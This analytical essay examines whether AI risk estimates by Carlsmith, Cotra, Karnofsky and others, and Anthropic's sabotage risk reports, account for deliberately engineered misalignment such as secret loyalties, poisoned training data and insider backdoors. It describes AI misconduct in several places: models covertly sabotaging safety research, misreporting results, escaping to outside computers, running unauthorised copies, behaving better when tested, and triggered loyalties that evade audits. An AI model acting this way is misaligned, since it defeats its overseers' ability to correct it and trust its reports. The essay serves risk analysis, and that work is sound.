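Karnofsky was Cotra's manager when she wrote the essay, and he published several pieces that build on it. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* he argues, for a general audience, that AI systems might become directed towards defeating humanity even if people build and deploy them "with good intentions". He keeps Cotra's assumptions that companies race ahead and take no specific countermeasures. He considers these a useful starting point because they show what happens by default and what a countermeasure would have to achieve. He also thinks companies might really take very few countermeasures, since the danger would not be obvious and the commercial pressure would be enormous.

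*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) drops the assumption of naive safety effort. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. This also partly relaxes the racing assumption, because Magma has time for some delay. The training method and Magma's good intentions stay the same.

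Karnofsky discusses many things Magma could do with the time. It could have one AI system argue for an answer and another argue against it, with a person or a third system as judge. The opposing system would look for deception that would fool a lone evaluator. Magma could break a long piece of AI-written code into parts small enough for people to check. It could examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, although researchers could not do much of this in 2022. It could also have less capable AI systems watch the most capable ones.

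He concludes that the risk is "serious but not inevitable", and that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it. He lists the main developers' caution among the factors that matter most. He does not give a probability, so we can't calculate how much the extra effort helps. But the company still means well and uses the same basic method, so his more hopeful conclusion has to come from the extra time and precautions. Much of the pessimism in Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption she made for the sake of discussion.

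In Karnofsky's scenario, other developers matter mainly as a reason for Magma not to wait, since a less careful company may build dangerous AI if Magma declines to. He describes these rivals as less cautious rather than malicious, but some of his proposed defences would also help against malicious people. For instance, Magma could use its AI systems to find and patch security holes, or to build tools that detect dangerous actions by misaligned AI systems or by humans using AI.

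Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) reuses Magma, placing the company a few months from the frontier of AI as of early 2025 and supposing that AI could readily automate AI research within three years at the latest. A safety plan is useful only to someone who wants safety, so it makes sense for the plan to give Magma good intentions, but that choice is not evidence of how many real developers share them.

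### Does the danger depend on malice?

The Magma story suggests a reason to leave malicious developers out of the analysis. Even developers who want safe systems would probably lose control of very powerful ones. Developers with worse intentions have no better training methods, so the rest of humanity would be no safer with them. Since the danger does not depend on malice, an analyst can concentrate on the hard technical problem.

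Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky gives this as a reason for excluding anyone. Cotra's stated reasons concern the structure of the debate, and she also wants to reach AI companies that care about safety in general but not specifically about takeover. A scenario about a well-meaning company suits that purpose because an executive cannot dismiss it by saying that his own company means well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, comes closer to stating the argument outright. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. According to MIRI, if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, everyone dies, whether the builder is a company, a military, a democracy or a dictatorship.

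MIRI's reason is that developers do not know how to give such a system any particular goal. MIRI thinks they are far from being able to build even an AI that follows wishes too literally, like the genie in the common comparison. Training rewards outward behaviour, and the resulting goals may be only loosely connected to what the trainers intended. On this view, a dictator who wanted a superintelligent servant would fail for the same reason as someone who wanted to use the system to help people.

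The strength of this argument depends first on how likely well-meaning developers are to fail. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes that kind of pessimism. It mainly suggests that developers could use AI systems of roughly human ability to solve the alignment problem. If they could run the equivalent of 10,000 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times normal speed, they would get far more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has done so far.

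MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for alignment research. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can make the AI systems doing that research trustworthy. This looks easier than aligning a superintelligence, since people would have a better chance of checking the work of systems near their own level. But if those systems had learned to play the training game, they might produce alignment research that looked good to Magma but did not work.

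The second step, that worse intentions make nobody safer, is easier to accept, with one qualification. A would-be dictator has a strong interest in keeping control of the system and might even be more careful about it than Magma. That would lower the chance of an AI takeover but not the danger to everyone else, who would face a dictator with an obedient and very powerful AI.

If both steps hold, there is a technical problem that good intentions do not solve. This rebuts the view that the world would be safe if only the right people built powerful AI first, and it justifies a great deal of research. But it does not measure the total risk or show that deliberate misalignment is a negligible part of it.

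Suppose an engineer shows that a bridge will probably collapse under ordinary traffic, without anyone bombing it. The engineer still hasn't learned how likely a bombing is. A bomber hardly changes the odds if the collapse is almost certain, but may become the main threat if the city repairs the bridge.

If unintended misalignment has a 90% chance of causing extinction, all other causes together can add at most ten percentage points, but if it has a 5% chance of causing existential catastrophe, as Carlsmith first estimated, they could add up to 95. So the argument from well-meaning developers shows that deliberate cases are negligible only if those developers are nearly certain to fail, and Cotra's estimate of "more likely than not" is well short of that. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason than pessimists to worry about what someone might do on purpose.

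Reducing the risk of misalignment could increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AI with general, human-like abilities could cause a catastrophe, and that aligned AI of the same kind would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse could exist in principle, but that many current methods plausibly do increase it. Misuse is broader than deliberate misalignment, but if they are right, a low estimate for unintended misalignment would be a poor reason to expect a low total risk.

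The Magma story can also mislead readers about existential risk as a whole. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give, including easier access to dangerous technologies, and that this danger does not depend on a rogue system escaping control. He thinks many people find the rogue system implausible and wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. A reader who rejects the Magma story could easily do the same, because the story contains no other danger, even though rejecting it rules out only one route to catastrophe.

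### Why the conclusion sets no limit on the total

Magma's good intentions lower the estimate and its low effort raises it, so the total risk could be higher or lower than the risk in Cotra's scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of takeover is 60% if Cotra's three assumptions hold and 10% if they do not, and that deliberate misalignment would cause a catastrophe in 20% of the futures without an unintended takeover. The total risk then depends heavily on how likely the three assumptions are to hold.

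| | Assumptions probably false | Assumptions probably true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that all three assumptions hold | 30% | 90% |
| Unintended takeover, assumptions hold | 18% | 54% |
| Unintended takeover, assumptions fail | 7% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from deliberate misalignment | 15% | 9% |
| Total | 40% | 64% |

The total in the first column is well below 60%, because real developers are usually more careful than Magma. The total in the second is slightly above 60%, because most developers resemble Magma and some people also cause harm on purpose. Carlsmith's joint estimate is a lower bound if one accepts his probabilities. Cotra's conclusion gives neither an upper nor a lower bound unless the reader also judges how likely her assumptions are and how much risk comes from deliberate cases.

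### Other analyses that start from a well-meaning developer

Some technical work on AI safety states the assumption as a fact about the industry. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) examines how a developer could use test results to argue that a model will not covertly pursue goals of its own. It starts by noting that developers "try to instill desirable goals", such as being helpful, harmless and honest, and defines misalignment as a gap between a system's objectives and those its developers intended. It also excludes catastrophes from misuse.

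The observation reasonably describes what most AI companies are trying to do. But once it is part of the definition, a system whose developers wanted it to be dangerous counts as aligned, as it does in Carlsmith's report.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment more broadly, as a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If society's intentions are the standard, a system built to seize power for its developer is misaligned even when it works as its developer intended.

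Technical work on safety can also account for malicious developers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and *Safety Cases* (2024) includes the possibility that a model contains a trojan, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Outsiders may have poisoned training data from the internet, or a malicious developer may have trained the trojan in. For the second possibility, *Safety Cases* suggests that the company demonstrate strong internal security. This is adequate against a disloyal employee, but it would offer little protection if the company's leaders had ordered the trojan.

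Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), divides risks into four areas, using the developer's intentions to distinguish some of them. In misuse, a user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the system did not foresee. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

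Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who has bad intentions, because stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI. In their definitions, the hostile party is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, and both act against the developer's wishes. A developer who wants to cause harm fits neither definition.

They do not deny that such developers could exist. They say that the four areas are not exhaustive and that real cases may combine several, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They also acknowledge that one company's restraint may achieve little if another developer races ahead with no regard for safety. But their subject is Google DeepMind's own approach, so they leave problems that need wider agreement to governance. A company deciding how to make its own systems safe can reasonably assume its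 own good intentions, but someone estimating the risk to the world has to consider every developer able to build such a system, including any with bad intentions.

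## AI companies' risk reports: harm by the model, not by people

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Unlike Carlsmith and Cotra, the company is writing about systems that exist, so it can test them, search their training data and watch how its staff use them. Carlsmith excludes power-seeking that a system's designers wanted, whereas Anthropic's early reports exclude harm in which anyone's bad intentions play a central role, whether that person trained the model, tampered with it or only used it.

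### What sabotage risk covers

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it plans to handle catastrophic risks. Karnofsky, who wrote the companion pieces to Cotra's scenario, was one of the report's four authors. Until then, the policy had mostly been applied to dangerous misuse by people, whereas the pilot examined dangers arising from the model's own behaviour.

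In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's misaligned autonomous actions contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This definition leaves out milder misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Sabotage risk is slightly broader than loss of control, which Anthropic expects would come about through sabotage but is only one possible result of it.

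The harm may come long after the sabotage. A model that helps with safety research might slightly misreport its results, again and again, until the company trusts a safeguard that does not work. The model could then exploit the weakness. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined eight such routes to catastrophe:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, across the board
- sabotaging particular safety projects
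- leaving back doors in code for future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- escaping to outside computers
- running unauthorised copies inside the company
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- manipulating decisions in major governments

The pilot report included a ninth scenario, in which the model leaks secrets to hurt its developer. Anthropic was least able to rule out this scenario, but also thought it was the furthest from catastrophe.

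In both reports, Anthropic excludes threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role", and gives no argument for the exclusion where it states it. The list of routes includes a model poisoning its successor's training data but not an employee planting the same examples in that data, even though the resulting model could be identical.

Readers can easily miss that a risk rating may leave out misuse by people. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) takes its headline from tests in which Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons and other crimes. It also reports that Anthropic considers the risk low but not negligible. Axios notes that this rating is for actions taken largely by the models themselves, so it does not cover the crimes in the headline.

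### The case for "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 rests on four claims:

1. Any model that comes out of its standard training practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
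4. Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace and to carry out complex long-term plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place.

A model has a coherent misaligned goal if it would pursue the goal flexibly in many situations and try to hide it from people. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. Its case there depends more on which situations it tested.

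Anthropic bases Claim 1 partly on experience. Many people had used earlier Claude models, some of them for important work, without seeing signs of a hidden goal, and Opus 4.6 closely resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also considers its training tasks too narrow to reward power-seeking. To check this, it gave Opus 4.5 detailed information about each training environment and asked it to score from 0 to 100 how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the wider world. Excluding a few environments where the grading failed, none scored above 18. The check is rough because it relies on one Claude model to judge the training of the next. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

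In this argument, Anthropic concedes that it cannot rule out sabotage of its training, even for a model no more capable than the last one and trained with the same practices. A training process's good record is evidence about the next model only if nobody has tampered with the process. Because intentional harm is out of scope, Anthropic can admit this gap without estimating how likely tampering is.

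Tampering would weaken the other claims too. If the disloyal employee's model favours the employee only when a certain phrase appears, Anthropic's assessment would probably never include that phrase. The model would not need to be good at deception, because the employee's choice of phrase would hide the behaviour. A model that could not carry out a long plan alone might manage it if the employee did the planning. The difficulty of producing misaligned models is also less reassuring, since a determined person can keep training a model until it stops confessing, as Anthropic's researchers did in one exercise.

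The evidence for the verdict on Opus 4.6 is much stronger if the model became misaligned by accident than if somebody corrupted it. None of this shows that the verdict is wrong. Anthropic does not consider any of its first three claims sufficient alone, and its monitoring and security could stop some attacks by people as well as by models.

"Very low but not negligible" is also hard to compare with Carlsmith's 5%. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason not to publish a number, but one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. The rating also covers only the company's own models at one stage of development, while Carlsmith's estimate covers every developer until 2070.

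### How the scope changed in 2026

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed its activities as a whole. It again rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible, and it placed several dangers involving people under other headings. It gave the same rating to the risk that small groups might use its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from novel weapons of this kind as low, with substantial uncertainty.

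Under another heading, automated research and development, Anthropic warned that AI could upset the balance of power within and between countries if it greatly accelerated research while remaining under human control. So on Anthropic's account, an AI that does exactly what it is told could contribute to a catastrophe without sabotage.

For each danger, Anthropic set out to judge how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate assumes that no company has worse security or worse intentions than Anthropic, so it doesn't measure the risk from the industry as it is.

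Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company had released only to selected customers. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger, and again said it could not definitively rule out deliberate corruption of the training data.

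Anthropic had changed the wording of the scope by the April assessment. That assessment covers actions that go against Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) or are otherwise self-evidently undesirable. It excludes "intentional misuse" and honest mistakes, although in the Opus 4.6 report Anthropic had counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one way sabotage could happen.

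A secretly loyal model fits this wording awkwardly. Its actions would presumably go against the constitution, so the wording would cover them, but a person gave the model that loyalty in order to misuse it, which may exclude them. Anthropic's list of ways it might accidentally train a misaligned model includes a back door that an attacker has deliberately inserted by poisoning the data.

By August, Anthropic had begun to include deliberate misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month, which mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, counts misalignment engineered by people or by AI systems towards the total expected harm. The total also includes harm from misalignment that emerges naturally, whether through eight listed routes or in some other way. Claim 8 of the report is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

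Anthropic argues that inserting a capable back door unnoticed would be difficult, given how it trains and monitors its models. It also argues that few people would want to, because people generally act in their own interest and would not benefit from a catastrophe.

The argument about motives is fairly convincing for someone who would die in the catastrophe, but less so for someone who wants power. The February *Risk Report* counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic harm, along with existential threats, and the leader of a successful coup could gain a great deal from such destabilization. The argument about difficulty is stronger, but it depends on Anthropic's precautions, so we can infer little from it about a developer with weaker ones.

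Claim 8 also gets much less attention than accidental misalignment. The argument for it fits on one page, while the case that the models do not have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment takes about twelve. Anthropic has better evidence about accidental misalignment, which may explain the difference, but the two ratings don't warrant equal confidence.

| Report | Main models | Treatment of human intent | Rating |
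| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Excludes threats in which intentional human harm is central | Very low but not negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same exclusion | Very low but not negligible |
| Company-wide report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Centres on AI acting autonomously, and treats weapons separately | Very low but not negligible |
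| Alignment update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Excludes intentional misuse | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Company-wide report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Assesses engineered misalignment in a separate claim | Low |

The August rating rose because of cybersecurity incidents, not because the scope had widened. These incidents, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported, involved the behaviour of models during tests, not a plot to corrupt them.

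### What outside reviewers examined

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses Anthropic's definition of sabotage risk, which covers only autonomous actions by the model, and agrees with Anthropic's verdict. That agreement is therefore no reassurance about people who tamper with the model.

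METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more critical of the case for Opus 4.6, but its main objection has the same scope. METR doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. This objection to Claim 2 is serious, and it would apply whether the model had been misaligned accidentally or deliberately.

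Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) discuss the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

METR had much more access for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had placed shifts in the balance of power under automated R&D, so a low rating for misalignment was never meant to cover them.

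### Other companies draw the line elsewhere

Google DeepMind's safety plan defines misalignment by the developer's intentions. If "the developer" means the company, the disloyal employee's model is misaligned, because the company never wanted it to serve the employee. But Anthropic would exclude the same model in its pilot, because the employee's intentions are central to the threat.

If the company's leaders order the secret loyalty themselves, the model falls outside both Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment and the scope of Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic's August category of engineered misalignment could include such a model, but only if the company were willing to assess its own leaders.

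Assessments that cover several companies can also concentrate on harm by the AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined misalignment risks from AI agents used inside frontier developers, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It focused particularly on rogue deployment, in which agents run outside their developer's control. This is a sensible subject for a shared assessment because all four companies have an interest in preventing it, whereas a company whose leaders wanted a secretly loyal model would have no interest in preventing one.

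### Can a company assess its own bad faith?

A company can investigate a disloyal employee much as it investigates fraud, because its leaders want to know the answer. Leaders who were responsible for a model's secret loyalty would already know about it, and would want everyone else to believe that the model was safe. They could publish the same low risk rating as an honest company, so the rating is poor evidence that leaders haven't done this, even if it is good evidence about accidents.

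Outside review helps only as far as the reviewers can check what the company tells them. Jurkovic and colleagues had no independent access to the models or the training data, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but reviewers who work only from a company's document are unlikely to find anything the company left out. In the review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, which would make concealment harder.

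A company has reasons to prefer one explanation of an incident over another, even without a plot. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained hacking by Claude. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. Whichever explanation is right, a set-up error is less damaging to a company that sells the model than a flaw in the model's goals, and sabotage by the company's own leaders would be far more damaging than either.

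In its April update, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with more capable models. Mowshowitz, reviewing the August report, had not expected the company to disclose all the problems it did. These embarrassing disclosures are a reason to trust Anthropic's account of its mistakes, but a weaker reason to rule out bad faith, since a company could be frank about its mistakes and still hide a crime.

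Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This recommendation assumes that a threat from a company's leaders is possible, but not that one is likely at Anthropic or anywhere else.

Anyone who seriously suspects a company's leaders of bad faith would have to doubt its whole report, including the test results, and the leaders' assurances about themselves would not help. A company can therefore reasonably leave the possibility of its own bad faith out of its risk rating. But an outsider who wants to know the risk from AI as a whole has to account for that possibility, and will need evidence that does not come from the company.

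## What counts as trying: intention, effort and whose intention it is

Wanting an aligned AI system, working to get one, and having the skill to succeed are three different things. Saying that the analyses so far concern developers who are "genuinely trying" to align their systems does not distinguish between them. A hospital may want to prevent infections but spend almost nothing on cleaning, or it may spend a fortune on a disinfectant that does not work. Its patients fall ill either way, but more money would help only in the first case.

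Cotra's imaginary company, Magma, wants a safe system but does little to prevent a takeover. Carlsmith sets no minimum for effort or skill.

The 2026 essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who wants a model to be loyal to him has to solve a version of the alignment problem. He might believe he has succeeded, hand power to the model, and discover that it has some other hidden goal. Discussions of AI takeover usually treat such attackers as the opposite of people working on alignment, but they can be sincerely trying to align the AI. They differ from well-meaning developers in whom they want it to serve.

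### Expecting trouble and deploying anyway

Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a designer's intentions can be unclear. AlphaGo's designers intended it to play well without foreseeing its every move, so people can intend behaviour they do not foresee. It is harder to classify behaviour that a designer expects but does not want, as when a designer thinks a system is likely to seek power and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts that power-seeking as unintended, but admits that this is not particularly principled and doubts that anyone can draw a principled line.

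Carlsmith also considered the words "unwanted" and "catastrophic". "Unwanted" would cover too much, because designers also wish their systems were more capable. He might want a StarCraft program to play even better, or to help him find love. "Catastrophic" would cover disasters that involve no power-seeking, and would miss power-seeking that does little harm by itself.

A rough test of intention is whether the designer would be disappointed if the system never sought power. Someone who built an AI to overthrow a government would have failed if it stayed harmless, whereas a company that deployed a risky trading system would be delighted.

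Carlsmith's choice also avoids an odd result. Suppose two companies deploy identical systems, but only one tests its system and finds a 30% chance that it will seek power. If power-seeking counted as intended whenever the developer expected it, his estimate would exclude the tested system and include the untested one. The risk from unintended misalignment would then appear to fall as developers learned more about the danger.

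Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, with emphasising this kind of case. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written primarily by Grace, explains why people who do not want extinction might still risk it. In one example, a customer can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The customer believes that such AI systems are gradually disempowering humanity, and cares about this, but one purchase adds very little to the problem.

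In another example, someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet thinks there is a 1% chance that it will threaten humanity. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Cancelling the project would be a bigger loss to them than either. People have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to deploy dangerous systems anyway.

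This argument works best when the danger is small, distant or spread over many decisions. It is weaker for a developer who expects one deployment to kill everyone within a year, since the developer would not survive to continue their career. But small risks alone are enough to make the classification problem common. For example, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 while rating its sabotage risk as very low but not negligible. Counting foreseen harm as deliberate would require a threshold for how likely the harm must be.

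*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) uses a similar case to question the usual categories. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it. Grace imagines a business owner who buys an AI strategist that will make his company thrive, although he suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. They eventually use all the universe's resources to keep 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

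This case looks like misalignment because the AI systems' values prevailed, and like misuse because the owner knowingly chose it. It may also have been an accident by legislators or the technology's makers, who left the decision to him. "Misuse" seems the weakest of the three labels, since the owner would presumably have been happy with a strategist that helped his business and left the universe alone. But calling the outcome an accident ignores that he foresaw it. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange exception.

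### When the designer wants the harm

Carlsmith also imagines Bob, who wants to maximise the number of paperclips and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips on every physically possible input, even if he makes a mistake that reduces the number of paperclips or kills Bob. Carlsmith uses the example to separate misalignment from error, but it also shows that a system can be aligned with a destructive designer.

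The example is harder to judge if Bob changes his mind. Carlsmith contrasts full alignment with "intent alignment", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term for a system trying to do what a particular person wants. If Bob lost interest in paperclips, an intent-aligned Fred would stop making them, but a Fred who merely shared Bob's original goal would carry on, perhaps against Bob's orders. Carlsmith's definition does not specify whether Bob's past or present intentions count, so it leaves open whether the second Fred is still aligned.

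Intention is also hard to classify when a developer wants AI to replace humanity and the plan goes wrong. Suppose he wanted a successor that would carry on science and art, but built one that cares only about paperclips. One could call its power-seeking intended, because he planned for it to take power, or unintended, because it serves an objective he would reject. He meant to build a misaligned system, but lacked the skill to give it the objective he wanted.

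### Whose intention counts

Carlsmith writes about aligning AI with "some human designer or set of designers". He disagrees with the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks the field should focus on situations with many AI systems and many human stakeholders. Carlsmith would feel substantially better about the future if people could align one system with one person. But even the people shaping a single system may want different things.

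Secret loyalties are an example of this problem. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, whom they call the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

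The loyalty can be narrow or broad. A model might perform one fixed action when it receives a password, or it might continually judge what would help its principal and choose its own methods. It might also just work harder for the principal or trust the principal's claims too readily.

If an employee trains such a loyalty into a company's model, Carlsmith's definition raises the same question as Google DeepMind's. The model is misaligned if "the designers" means the company, but aligned if it means the employee. Carlsmith does not say which he means. The first reading seems more natural, since we would not normally call someone who tampers with a car one of its designers.

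An executive is harder to treat as an intruder. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders among the possible attackers on a model, with motives such as ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign state, and describes them as limited to their own access and expertise. But a chief executive can order other people or AI systems to do the work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk for secret loyalties. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, without any other human knowing.

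If the company's intention is whatever its leader orders, this model does what the company intended. A better standard might be what the company has decided through its proper procedures and is willing to disclose to its board, staff and auditors. By that standard, neither a chief executive's secret order nor an employee's tampering counts as the company's intention. The standard fails, however, if the whole leadership openly agrees to build a system that the public would reject.

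Outside attackers are easier to classify because they are not designers of the company's model. According to *AI Integrity*, a state might break into a company's network, recruit an insider or compromise a supplier, while terrorists would be more likely to poison public datasets. A poisoned model that seeks power is misaligned under a literal reading of Carlsmith's definition, because its objectives cause behaviour that its designers did not intend. However, his arguments for expecting misalignment are about the difficulty of training, not attackers.

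People can modify published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, without breaking into anything. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train secret loyalties into such models as proofs of concept, and that tests that examine only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect these loyalties. Carlsmith does not count changes to a system's weights as inputs, so it makes sense to treat the modified model as a new system designed by the person who modified it. If it seeks power as that person wished, it is aligned, regardless of the original developer's good intentions.

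Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 excludes intentional human harm, but that exclusion describes the report's main subject better than its exact limits, because the report discusses several threats in which a human's intentions are central. Anthropic warns that a competent attacker could poison training data with detailed instructions on what to do and how copies of the model should coordinate. This could make the model better at getting past safeguards, although it would still have to adapt to events the attacker had not foreseen. Anthropic also finds it hard to rule out planted back doors in models that governments use, though it knew of no successful attack.

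### Where a motive comes from and what it is

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates two questions about a model that schemes. One is whether someone inserted its motive or the motive emerged accidentally from training. The other is whether the motive is loyalty to a principal or something else. Together they give four combinations:

| | Loyalty to a principal | Another motive |
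| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted intentionally | An employee tampers with training data to make the model loyal to the employee | An extremist poisons training data to insert an ideology |
| Emerged accidentally | A badly designed reward makes the model loyal to the chief executive | The model develops a drive for self-preservation |

Discussions of AI risk tend to cover only loyalties that someone inserts into a system and drives that arise by accident. The essay argues that this is fair because most of the probability lies in those two cases, but it gives no figures.

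Accidental loyalty could arise in several ways. A model that can identify the company that made it could easily represent the goal of serving that company's leader. Serving the leader might also earn reward in training, and the human writing that models learn from contains many characters who are loyal to their creators. The author suggests that something like this may have happened when the chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. An undisclosed accidental loyalty could fall under Kwon and colleagues' definition but not Forethought's. An auditor who finds that a model favours someone may not be able to tell which definition applies, because the behaviour does not show how the loyalty arose.

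The author worries less about accidental loyalties, since a chief executive who did not plan one is more likely to report it and help remove it. But an executive who discovers the loyalty might instead keep quiet and use it. Classifying this case only by the loyalty's accidental origin would miss the executive's deliberate decision to leave it in place.

The author thinks it unlikely that someone will insert an ideology into a model. Few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and are able to subvert an AI company's training, whereas many employees have ordinary self-interest. It may also be easier to make a model obey someone than to give it all of that person's values. These are good reasons to expect insiders to insert loyalties rather than ideologies, but the first is weak for models with published weights, since people who modify those do not need to subvert a company.

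### A model organism that gets loose

Researchers sometimes deliberately train misaligned models, called model organisms, so they can study them. Anthropic trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company, but did not explicitly train them to hide this. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless models.

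Suppose a model like this escaped and caused a catastrophe. Its makers gave it the bad objective deliberately but wanted it to stay in the laboratory. Similarly, scientists may grow a virus on purpose and release it by accident. Whether the catastrophe counts as deliberate or accidental depends on whether one asks how the model got its objective or whether anyone wanted the result.

A model organism could also cause harm without escaping. If transcripts of its behaviour got into another model's training data, that model might pick up the same objective, even though nobody intended it. An employee who had inserted a secret loyalty might even blame it on this kind of accident, though according to the essay on secret loyalties, that excuse probably wouldn't survive scrutiny.

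### How the three texts would class the cases

The table applies each text's definitions and assumptions to these cases. Most entries are inferences, because the texts discuss few of the cases directly. "Undecided" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Case | Carlsmith | Cotra | Anthropic's sabotage reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer expects power-seeking but deploys anyway | Included as unintended | Outside the scenario, since Magma believes its model is safe | Probably included, since the model causes the harm |
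| AI faithfully serves a destructive designer | Excluded as aligned | Outside the scenario | Excluded |
| Employee inserts a secret loyalty | Undecided: is the employee a designer? | Outside the scenario | Excluded if the employee's intent is central, though data poisoning is discussed |
| Executive orders a secret loyalty | Undecided: is a secret order the designers' intention? | Outside the scenario | Excluded |
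| Outsider poisons the training data | Included on a literal reading | Outside the scenario | Excluded if the attacker's intent is central, though data poisoning is discussed |
| Someone modifies published weights to cause harm | Excluded if that person designed the new system | Outside the scenario | Excluded |
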